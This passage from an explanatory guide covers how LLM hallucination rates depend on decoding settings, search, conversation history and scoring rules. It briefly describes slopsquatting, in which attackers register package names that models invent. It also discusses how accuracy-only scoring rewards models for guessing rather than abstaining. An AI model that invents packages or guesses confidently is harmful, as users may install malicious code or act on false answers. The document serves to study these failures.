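Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the fewest tokens, starting from the most likely, whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.7, the software would drop "June", and the chance of "March" would rise to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. With top-p at 0.5, it would keep only "May", and the right month could never appear.

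In tests of large models, temperature has mattered much less than this example suggests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long answers with citations, measured hallucination rates of 60.0% and 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at temperatures of 0 and 1. For GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, the rate stayed between 77.1% and 77.5% at three temperatures. One possible reason is that the changes cancel out. Random drawing corrects some answers where the truth is the second most likely option and introduces errors in others where it is the most likely. If so, many individual answers can change while the average stays about the same.

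### Right and wrong answers to the same prompt

*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* shows how much answers can vary by chance alone. The study tested ten open models with up to 32 billion weights, all pretrained but not yet trained as assistants. Its 200 prompts covered 100 recurring events, with one about each event in 2020 and one about the same event in 2022. Each model answered each prompt 150 times under identical settings, for 300,000 answers in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as right, wrong or an admission of not knowing, and its labels matched human labels on 87.9% of the 1,000 answers that people checked.

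The researchers then kept only prompts for which a model had given several right answers. They removed admissions of not knowing, as well as cases with too few right or wrong answers or with labels that were too uncertain. About 77% of the answers remained. For many of these prompts, the same weights had produced both true and false answers, and the researchers conclude that hallucinations come mainly from failures to retrieve information the model has, rather than from missing information.

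That conclusion is too strong, given how the prompts were selected. A model that lacks a fact altogether will rarely give several right answers, so the selection removed many of the prompts where missing information would have shown up. It probably also kept some prompts that the model answered correctly only by luck. A model that guesses a month at random will be right about 12 times in 150. The study does show that one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, and that one right answer is weak evidence that it will be right next time. It can't show how many of the questions people ask would get both right and wrong answers.

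The wrong answers to a prompt also tended to vary more than the right ones. Once people or a judge had labelled 30 to 50 answers to a prompt, the researchers could sort the rest automatically with an F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of about 91%. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore a useful warning sign, and some systems answer only when two samples agree. But when the model strongly favours a wrong answer, like "May" under greedy decoding, it repeats that answer every time, so there is no disagreement to detect.

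### How one wrong token leads to others

A language model computes the probability of each token from all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p(t_1) \times p(t_2 \mid t_1) \times p(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \times \dots$$

Once the software has picked "May" for Zhu, every later factor depends on "May". Suppose the user also asked for Zhu's star sign, and the model goes on to write "16". The most likely continuation is now "Taurus", which is correct for someone born on 16 May. But Zhu was born on 16 March and is a Pisces, so a grader who counts false statements records two errors, even though only one pick went wrong.

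Pretraining encourages a model to stay consistent with an error it has already made. In most documents, later sentences agree with earlier ones. A biography, for example, rarely states a date of birth and then withdraws it in the next sentence. The model therefore learns to give high probabilities to continuations that fit the preceding text.

Models that write out their reasoning first withdraw statements more often, as in the Mount Everest example from the first section, because reinforcement learning rewards them for ending with the right answer. But if they don't correct a wrong date while reasoning, they generate the final answer from text that already contains it.

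### How an error carries over to the next turn

Chat applications normally send the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, so a false statement in the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. HalluHard measures hallucination over several turns. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research-paper questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

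A test conversation runs as follows:

1. The model under test answers the opening question. The prompt tells it to support its factual claims with citations inside the text.
2. A second model plays the user. It reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question.
3. The model under test answers with the whole conversation as input. The second and third steps repeat once, for three answers in total.
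4. A judging program picks out claims that come with a citation, searches the web, opens the cited sources (including PDFs) and checks whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim.

The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail either part of the last step. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations and sampled five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so there the judge checks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole answer.

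These rules are strict. Under the instructions for legal cases, a citation fails if the year or page number is wrong, and a claim fails if the source supports it only in part. In the paper's example, a model cites a real benchmark correctly but describes its questions as time-sensitive, when the benchmark's designers required answers that don't change over time. The judge counts the whole claim as a hallucination. A rate of 60% therefore means that 60% of the sampled claims failed the check against their own citations, not that 60% of what the model wrote was false.

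In law, research and medicine, the rate rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later in the conversation. The counts were 34 of 166 (20.5%) for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 10 of 256 (3.9%) for Claude Opus 4.5, and 16 of 433 (3.7%) for DeepSeek's reasoning model.

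These counts show that errors carry over, but this may not explain the whole rise. For most of the models tested, more than 90% of the wrong references did not reappear. As the conversation went on, the simulated user also asked about details of the previous answer, which are harder to get right. Counting repeated references also misses some effects of an early mistake, since a model can draw a new false conclusion from it, as with Zhu's star sign. A direct test would replace the mistakes in the first answer with correct statements, rerun the later turns with the same questions, and compare the rates.

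The coding results support the idea that the questions matter, because the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn even though the models' earlier mistakes were still in the context. Fan and colleagues noticed that coding conversations begin with a broad request, such as building an application, and then narrow to fixing a single function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

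A test made up of single questions can therefore miss errors that appear only in longer conversations, or overstate the hallucination rate for tasks like coding that get narrower as they go on.

### Why the same error comes back

Inference never changes the weights, so a user who points out that Zhu was born in March corrects the error only in that conversation. The original probabilities still apply to the next user's question. If 1,000 people ask in separate conversations and the software samples at a temperature of 1, about 500 will read "May", 200 will read "June" and 300 will read the correct month, March.

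The error can recur until the model or the system around it changes. The company may train the model further, perhaps on conversations that include corrections, and release new weights. Or it may keep the same weights and change the configuration, for instance by turning on web search. An application that stores memories can keep the correction, but only for the user who made it.

Recurring errors can be a security problem. When models write code, they sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called slopsquatting. An attacker finds out which package names a model tends to invent, registers one on a public site and uploads malicious code under that name. Developers who install the package on the model's advice then run the attacker's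 program. The attack is practical because, as earlier research found, models often invent the same names when they repeat a task. An attacker can therefore find these names by asking the model enough test questions, without access to its weights.

### Changing the rate without changing the weights

The configuration can change the hallucination rate a great deal, and web search has some of the largest measured effects. Fan and colleagues ran two models from late 2025 with and without web search. The table gives the models' hallucination rates in percent.

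| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Claude's average was higher than GPT-5.2's without search but lower with it. In two cells, the rate rose with search by 2.1 and 3.3 points, which could be chance.

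On the research questions, search eliminated most invented references. The share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source didn't support remained common, at 29.5% for Claude and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could find through search but not open. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedias, which may explain much of the gap between the two models.

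OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-5 with two public sets of prompts. LongFact's prompts are for detailed answers about concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore's are for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. Two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the percentage of claims with errors.

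| Model and setting | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking, no search | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking, search | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o3, no search | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o3, search | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini, no search | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini, search | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

Search helped most with biographies, which are full of dates and places that a model has to recall one by one. It removed about three quarters of o3's errors on biographies, but only about a quarter of its errors on general concepts. The smaller o4-mini had a higher error rate on concepts with search than without it. A single figure for the effect of search would be misleading, because the effect depends on the questions as well as the model.

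The effect of reasoning effort is less predictable. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 75.8% over all subjects without reasoning and 76.8% with it. On the hardest cases in *HalluWorld* (2026), another benchmark, thinking slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's average, from 19.5% to 17.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's, from 20.0% to 17.9%.

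More effort also tends to produce longer and more detailed answers, so the hallucination rate can fall while the number of hallucinated claims rises. Raising Claude Opus 4.5 from low to high effort increased the number of claims in the legal sample from 1,184 to 1,454. The rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%, but the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 550 to about 650.

Reasoning can also affect whether a model answers. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure facts. DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend.

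Instructions can have an even larger effect, as in the experiment with GPT-5-mini by Kalai and colleagues. The user's wording matters too. Djire and colleagues told small models to install and use packages that do not exist. Mistral-7B had invented 8% to 25% of its package names on ordinary requests, depending on the programming language, but with these prompts it invented 47% to 77%. The false name was already in the input, so it influenced the output just as a model's own earlier mistake would.

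Operators can also store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which engineers call quantization. Rounding the weights shifts every probability slightly. Usually the reader sees no difference, but if two candidates are nearly tied, at 0.401 and 0.399 for example, rounding can swap them. Greedy decoding then picks the other candidate, and the rest of the answer can change too. The rounded copy may carry the same name as the original, but it has different weights. Its hallucination rate could be higher or lower, and a tester has to run the copy to find out.

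Anyone can host an open model, and hosts can choose different levels of numerical precision, default temperatures and hidden instructions. Two companies can therefore offer "the same" model with different hallucination rates.

Even with a closed model, a different model from the one the user chose may produce the answer. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT users reached their usage limit for GPT-5, a mini version of the model took over. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a case from 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions, and the testing company Vals AI used an optional setting that passed those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The combination scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting the refusals as failures instead gave a score of 55.56%. These figures are for accuracy, and a refusal is not a hallucination, but a tester who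 measured hallucinations with the same setting would be measuring a mixture of two models.

### Defences against invented packages

Since configuration has such an influence, it is natural to ask whether a good one could remove hallucinations from a model that nobody retrains. Invented software packages are a convenient test case because a computer can check whether a name exists. Djire and colleagues gave 4,000 coding tasks, 1,000 for each of four programming languages, to eight small open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They compared each model's suggestions with the complete public package lists of March 2026, together with the modules that come with the language. Besides the default setting, which drew tokens at a temperature of 1, they tried seven defences:

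- Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token.
- Contrastive decoding lowers the scores of tokens that a weaker model also finds likely.
- DoLa compares the model's late layers with its early ones and favours tokens that gain probability in between.
- Active layer-contrastive decoding does the same, but only at positions where the model is uncertain.
- Nudging takes a token from a second model, one already trained as an assistant, when the first model's best candidate has a probability below 0.4.
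- Self-Refine asks the model to criticise and revise its own answer, up to five times.
- Retrieval looks up five packages in the public list and adds them to the prompt.

The table compares the default with the four defences that lowered the average rate. The rates are averages over all 32 combinations of model and language. The last two columns cover only Python, and the number of real packages is calculated from the number suggested and the share the models invented.

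| Setting | Average share of invented packages | Python packages suggested | Of these, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 29.7% | 79,965 | about 60,200 |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 47,796 | about 38,600 |
| Self-Refine | 25.6% | 39,465 | about 32,000 |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 17,628 | about 13,900 |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 59,910 | about 53,000 |

Retrieval had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations. In Python, Ruby and Rust it helped in nearly every case, and for Gemma 1B, a small Google model, it cut the rate in Rust from 39.9% to 2.9%. In JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average change across all eight was an increase of 12.7 percentage points. Djire and colleagues suspect the index of JavaScript packages or the way they searched it. Like web search, a defence that adds text to the prompt depends on the quality of that text.

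Greedy decoding helped less, and its effect was uneven. It halved the rate for Alibaba's Qwen 1.5B in Rust, from 63.1% to 31.7%, and raised it for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B from 49.1% to 70.7%. This would be expected if the most likely name was usually real for Qwen and usually invented for DeepSeek-Coder. Djire and colleagues recommend greedy decoding as a fallback because its average rate matches Self-Refine's and is well below the default. That average may be unreliable, because two of the eight models have identical published rates under greedy decoding and the default setting in all four languages. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, since the default setting samples at random.

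Nudging failed badly on the two DeepSeek models. On the other six, the hallucination rate with nudging averaged about 17%, the same as with retrieval, without looking anything up. But with nudging, the models suggested fewer than a quarter as many real Python packages as before (last column of the table). A model that suggests almost nothing can have a very low hallucination rate, so the rate should come with a measure of how much useful output is left.

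Djire and colleagues built such a measure. They had derived each task from a real package, so they could check whether a model's suggestions included that package or others with similar descriptions. Greedy decoding scored best on all five versions of this measure, ahead of Self-Refine and nudging. The comparison seems to leave out retrieval, so it doesn't settle whether retrieval finds packages suitable for the task or merely real ones.

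The methods that interfere with individual tokens also introduced syntax errors when the models wrote complete programs instead of lists of packages. With the default setting or greedy decoding, six of the eight models produced almost no syntax errors. In the worst case, nudging with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, 29% of the Rust programs had errors that prevented a code checker from reading them.

The defences differed more in effectiveness when the prompts named fake packages. Methods that only adjust token probabilities gave little reliable protection, because they don't check whether a package exists and a fake name in the prompt makes the model more likely to generate that name. Retrieval or Self-Refine had the lowest hallucination rate in 29 of 32 combinations. Retrieval cut Gemma 4B's rate in Python from 77.2% to 11.4%. In Ruby, more than half of the package names that most models produced were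 still invented, whichever defence was used.

All eight models are small, and Djire and colleagues chose them partly because small models invent more packages. These effects may differ in size in the largest models. The differences between languages and model families are a good reason to test a defence on the system that will use it.

### What to fix and record before measuring

A tester should settle the configuration before asking the first question and publish it with the result. To find the rate that users of a product experience, the tester copies the users' settings. To compare two models, the tester keeps the settings the same for both as far as the companies allow. The record should cover the following:

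- **Model version and date.** Product names stay the same while the models behind them change. OpenAI warned that its figures for o3 in the GPT-5 report came from the latest version and might differ from those it had published at launch. Use a dated snapshot if there is one.
- **Access route and fallbacks.** Note whether the answers came from the app or the developer interface, and which model wrote each one if a router, a usage limit or a refusal can bring in another. Otherwise the rate may describe a mixture.
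- **Host and numerical precision.** For an open model, name the company or machine that ran it and the precision of the weights, because rounding can change close decisions between tokens.
- **Instructions.** Keep the full text, including the format the prompt asks for. Djire and colleagues used a prompt that requested a list of packages and no other text, which leaves little room for a model to explain that it doesn't know a suitable one.
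- **Search, documents and other tools.** Record whether they were on and what the model could open. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic tested the factual knowledge of its Claude Mythos Preview model without search or other tools, so those scores say little about a product that looks things up.
- **Reasoning effort and answer length.** OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes separate settings for the two. Both can change the number of claims in an answer, and therefore the total by which the tester divides. A special mode needs its own test: OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on GPT-5's "pro" setting, which does more computing in parallel, because it judged the results for the ordinary thinking model to be a good guide.
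- **Temperature, top-k and top-p.** These decide whether a second-placed answer ever appears. Some companies don't let testers choose. Fan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for most models, but could not set it for GPT models and followed Google's advice to leave Gemini 3 at 1.0. In such cases, record the default.
- **Conversation history and memory.** Start a new conversation for each question and turn stored memories off, unless the test is about longer conversations. An error or a correction from one question could otherwise affect the next. In a test with several turns, report the rate for each turn.
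- **Processing after the answer.** List any step that revises, filters or withholds answers, such as Self-Refine, and count how many answers remain after it.
- **Number of runs.** One run shows one draw from the probabilities. Decide in advance how often to repeat each question, and keep every answer, so that nobody can pick the best run afterwards.

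## Deciding what to count and how to score it

After fixing the configuration and collecting the answers, a tester has to choose the numerator and denominator of the hallucination rate. Papers and product announcements use the term "hallucination rate" for several different fractions. For example, as of December 2026, the top model on one well-known test gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions but has a hallucination rate of about 57%.

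### Four fractions with one name

On a test of short questions with one right answer each, most responses are right, wrong or an abstention. The wrong ones are the hallucinations, and they go on top of the fraction. Testers differ over what goes underneath. Short names make the versions easier to keep apart:

- Wrong per question: wrong answers divided by all the questions asked.
- Wrong per attempt: wrong answers divided by the questions the model tried to answer.
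- Wrong per miss: wrong answers divided by the questions the model failed to answer correctly, whether it got them wrong or abstained.
- False per claim: false claims divided by all the claims checked. This one is for longer answers, which can contain dozens of claims.

Results from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the fractions can differ. Kalai and colleagues used the first two models in the table to explain the problem on OpenAI's website. The results for the other two come from OpenAI's report on GPT-5. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns can be calculated from the first three.

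| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26 | 54 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75 | 76 | 99 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 40 | 42 | 89 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | 31 | 74 | 35 |

For GPT-5-thinking-mini, wrong per attempt is 26/(22 + 26), or 54%, and wrong per miss is 26/(26 + 52), or 33%. It does better than o4-mini on all three fractions, but the gap is 49 percentage points on wrong per question and only 22 on wrong per attempt. Its main advantage is that it abstained on about half the questions, and it was still wrong on more than half of those it answered.

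The ranking of the models in the two lower rows depends on the column, so a company could truthfully advertise either one as hallucinating less. GPT-5-thinking-nano, the smallest model in the family, gave fewer wrong answers per question than the full-size GPT-5-thinking because it abstained so often. But about three quarters of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 42% for the larger model.

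OpenAI's report uses "hallucination rate" for both the share of SimpleQA questions answered incorrectly and the share of claims in long answers that are false. Without web search, GPT-5-thinking has a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA and 1.1% on LongFact's questions about concepts. The questions also differ, so the difference in definition explains only part of the gap.

### How AA-Omniscience counts

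Wrong per miss is the "hallucination rate" of Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of specialist knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without search or documents, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstained ($a$), which gives two scores:

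$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer counts +1, a wrong one −1, and partial answers and abstentions count 0. A model with a net score of zero gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

The current version, 1.1, leaves out questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of its answers must be wrong. It missed 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. (The published figures are rounded,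 so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rate on the page, at 4%, but their accuracy must be well below Fable's. Another setting of Fable 5.2 placed third with a net score of 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored higher than that. With a 4% hallucination rate, a net score of 64 implies an accuracy of about 65%. The model would fail to answer 35% of the questions correctly and give wrong answers to 4% of those, or 1.4% of the total. On 1,000 questions, a Gemini model at that ceiling would give 650 right answers and 14 wrong ones, compared with about 790 and 120 for Fable, which is 140 fewer right answers and 106 fewer wrong ones.

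Fable's score may include answers from another model, because the test allowed the kind of fallback described in the previous section. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 this way and found that about 8% of the tasks in its overall index went to the other model.

### When learning a fact raises the rate

A model's wrong-per-miss rate can rise when it learns more answers. Of the 3,000 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 2,370 right and 360 wrong, and it abstains or answers partially on the other 270. If further training taught it the answers to 30 of those 270, it would still give 360 wrong answers but miss 600 questions instead of 630, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. If it learned all 270, every remaining miss would be a wrong answer and the rate would be 100%.

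This also affects Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The 30 new right answers would raise the index by 0.10 points through accuracy and lower it by 0.14 through the hallucination rate, so a developer who wanted the highest index would do slightly better to leave those facts out.

On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) similarly reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but a worse hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The two models differed much less in the share of all questions they answered wrongly (23.8% against 22.0%). Their net scores, calculated from these figures, were both about 43.

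A model that knows very little can have a low hallucination rate if it usually answers "I don't know", and a program that printed that every time would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion weights, has the third-lowest rate on the current page, at 8%. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%.

The net score is harder to game, but a program that never answers would still get zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when the test came out in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that never answered would still score 0. The issue matters less now that the best models score in the sixties.

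### Matching the fraction to the decision

The operator of a public chatbot can estimate how many false answers it will give from "wrong per question", the share of all questions it answers incorrectly. At 12%, a thousand questions produce about 120 false answers. Reports should include accuracy alongside this rate, since a model can reduce the rate to zero by never answering.

A person who already has an answer from the model needs the wrong-per-attempt rate, which excludes questions on which the model abstained. Fable 5.2 got about 13% of its attempted answers wrong on this test, so a reader with a question of similar difficulty should expect roughly one answer in eight to be wrong.

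Wrong per miss is most useful to a developer who wants a model to recognise when it lacks an answer, for example so that it can run a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with a low rate may suit this kind of work even if it knows little, and give the example of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. The measure is also fair for comparing models of equal accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both got 39% of the original questions right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok therefore gave fewer wrong answers overall, to 39% of all questions compared with 49% for GPT-5.

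The share of claims that are false predicts how many corrections an editor will make when checking a long answer line by line. If someone will forward the whole document without reading it, the share of documents with at least one false claim is more relevant.

A test report can serve all of these readers by publishing the number of right, wrong and partial answers and the number of abstentions. Anyone can then work out the fraction they need. A single percentage without its denominator can't be converted into the other fractions.

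### From false claims to affected answers

If an answer contains $n$ claims, and each is false with probability $q$ independently of the rest, then

$$P(\text{at least one false claim}) = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If 1% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and a report with 100 claims has a 63% chance. Two models with the same claim-level error rate can therefore differ a lot in how many of their answers contain an error if one writes longer answers.

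The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and 20 of the 2,000 claims are false, the claim-level rate is 1%. Those false claims affect 20 answers if each is in a different answer, but only one if they are all in the same answer. The formula predicts about 18 in either case.

False claims tend to cluster for at least two reasons. One error leads to others, as when a wrong birthday produced a wrong star sign, and some topics are harder than others. Suppose half the answers are about famous people and contain no errors, while the other half are about obscure people and have 10% of their claims wrong. The average error rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that 64% of 20-claim answers contain an error. The true share is half of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 44%. Variation in difficulty always makes the true share lower than the formula predicts,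 because the curve flattens as $q$ grows, since an answer with five errors still counts as only one affected answer.

Directly counting the answers that contain false claims is safer. OpenAI did this, and also measured the claim-level rate, when it tested GPT-5 on real conversations. Counting answers also protects against padding, since adding true claims lowers the claim-level rate without removing any false ones.

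### Partial answers, hedges and severity

Jackson and colleagues illustrate partial answers with a question about the heating value of coal coke, which must be given to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "28.0" is wrong, and "25" is only partially correct because it lacks the required detail. They count a partial answer the same as an abstention in both of their scores.

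The boundary between correct, partially correct and incorrect answers can be hard to draw. For a question about a version of NumPy, a software library, the grading instructions class "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is "1.5.0", although they also describe it as correct but incomplete. When the reference is a company profit of 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is only partially correct because it has more detail than the reference, but "100.2 million" is fully correct when the reference is 100 million.

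Such rules can change the result noticeably. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right and about 23.8% wrong, which leaves about 2.4% for partial answers. If the grader counted those as wrong, the hallucination rate would rise from 72.6% to about 80%. This is another reason to report partial answers separately.

Hedged answers raise a similar problem. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model says it isn't aware of who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet. The instructions class this response as an abstention, so the model gets no credit for naming him and would not have been penalized if both names had been wrong. This seems reasonable for an answer that begins by admitting ignorance. It is less clear how to score "probably 16 March", which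 many readers will take as 16 March.

Suppose a model taking a 1,000-question test gives 600 unhedged right answers, 100 unhedged wrong ones, 150 abstentions, and 150 hedged answers, of which 100 are wrong. The model is wrong on 20% of questions if hedged answers count as attempts, but on 10% if they count as abstentions. A tester should choose the rule before looking at the answers, and preferably report hedged answers as a separate group. Kalai and colleagues call their own categories of correct, incorrect and abstained "deliberately simple", and would like to see tests that can handle phrases such as "I would guess". Such tests would need to check whether answers a model marks as "probably" true are right about as often as a reader would expect from that word.

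None of these fractions reflects how severe an error is. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry. The direction of the error also matters, since a sign that overstates the lift's capacity is more dangerous than one that understates it.

Some testers grade errors by severity. In its test on real conversations, OpenAI counted both major and minor errors when scoring individual claims, but only major errors when scoring whole answers. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of 120 legal tasks, gives a task a score of zero if the document contains any material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This suits law, where one invented precedent can ruin a filing. By contrast, HalluHard, the test of cited claims described in the previous section, treats a wrong page number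 the same as an invented case.

A tester can also give each grade a weight and report a weighted average, but the right weights depend on how the system is used. An error that is minor in a pub quiz may be major on a medicine label. Reporting a separate count for each grade lets readers apply their own weights.

### What a penalty does to guessing

Test scores affect what a model does as well as describing it, because developers compare versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest.

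Accuracy, the most common score, gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If it guesses on 365 such questions, it will on average get one right and 364 wrong, which gives it a higher accuracy than a model that abstains every time. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never a model's best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever it believes about the possible answers.

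They also looked at ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has judges rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A model may therefore still score higher by making something up.

The traditional remedy, familiar from school exams, is to take points off for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p - L(1-p)$ on average. This is more than the zero for abstaining when

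$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, any guess that could be right is worth making.

A tester can get the same effect without negative marks by giving a wrong answer 0 and an abstention a credit of $t$. An answer is then worth $p$ on average, so the model should answer when $p$ exceeds $t$. The two systems differ only in scale, since subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the scores under the penalty system.

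Even a very small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's accuracy was two percentage points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini's, but its error rate was 49 points higher. The penalty cancels o4-mini's lead once $L$ reaches 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini.

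The choice between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 is closer. If Gemini's accuracy is at its ceiling of about 65%, Gemini scores higher when the penalty is above roughly 1.3. If its accuracy is 50%, the penalty would have to be above about 2.9. The right penalty depends on what happens after somebody reads a false answer, so no test can determine it.

An operator can estimate $L$ from costs. Suppose a right answer from a support chatbot saves $10 and a wrong one costs $30 to fix. Then $L = 3$, and the bot should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If each abstention also costs $2, because a human has to take over, the threshold drops to 70%. With probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $10p - 30(1-p)$ dollars on average, which exceeds −2 when $p$ is above 70%.

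### Telling the model the rules

If the tester applies a penalty afterwards without stating it in the prompt, the model can't distinguish a quiz with no penalty for guessing from a setting where a wrong answer has serious consequences. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question, for instance that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. They call this an open rubric, and a question without the rule a closed one.

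In February 2026 they tested the idea with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether a developer who looks only at scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The method works like this:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. If they don't, the model abstains.

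With the open rubric, the researchers added the rule to every prompt, using thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. At a threshold of zero, the rule was always to make a best guess, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, for the two lowest thresholds. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary answers and the second is for the two-answer method. Without a penalty, the score equals the accuracy.

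| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
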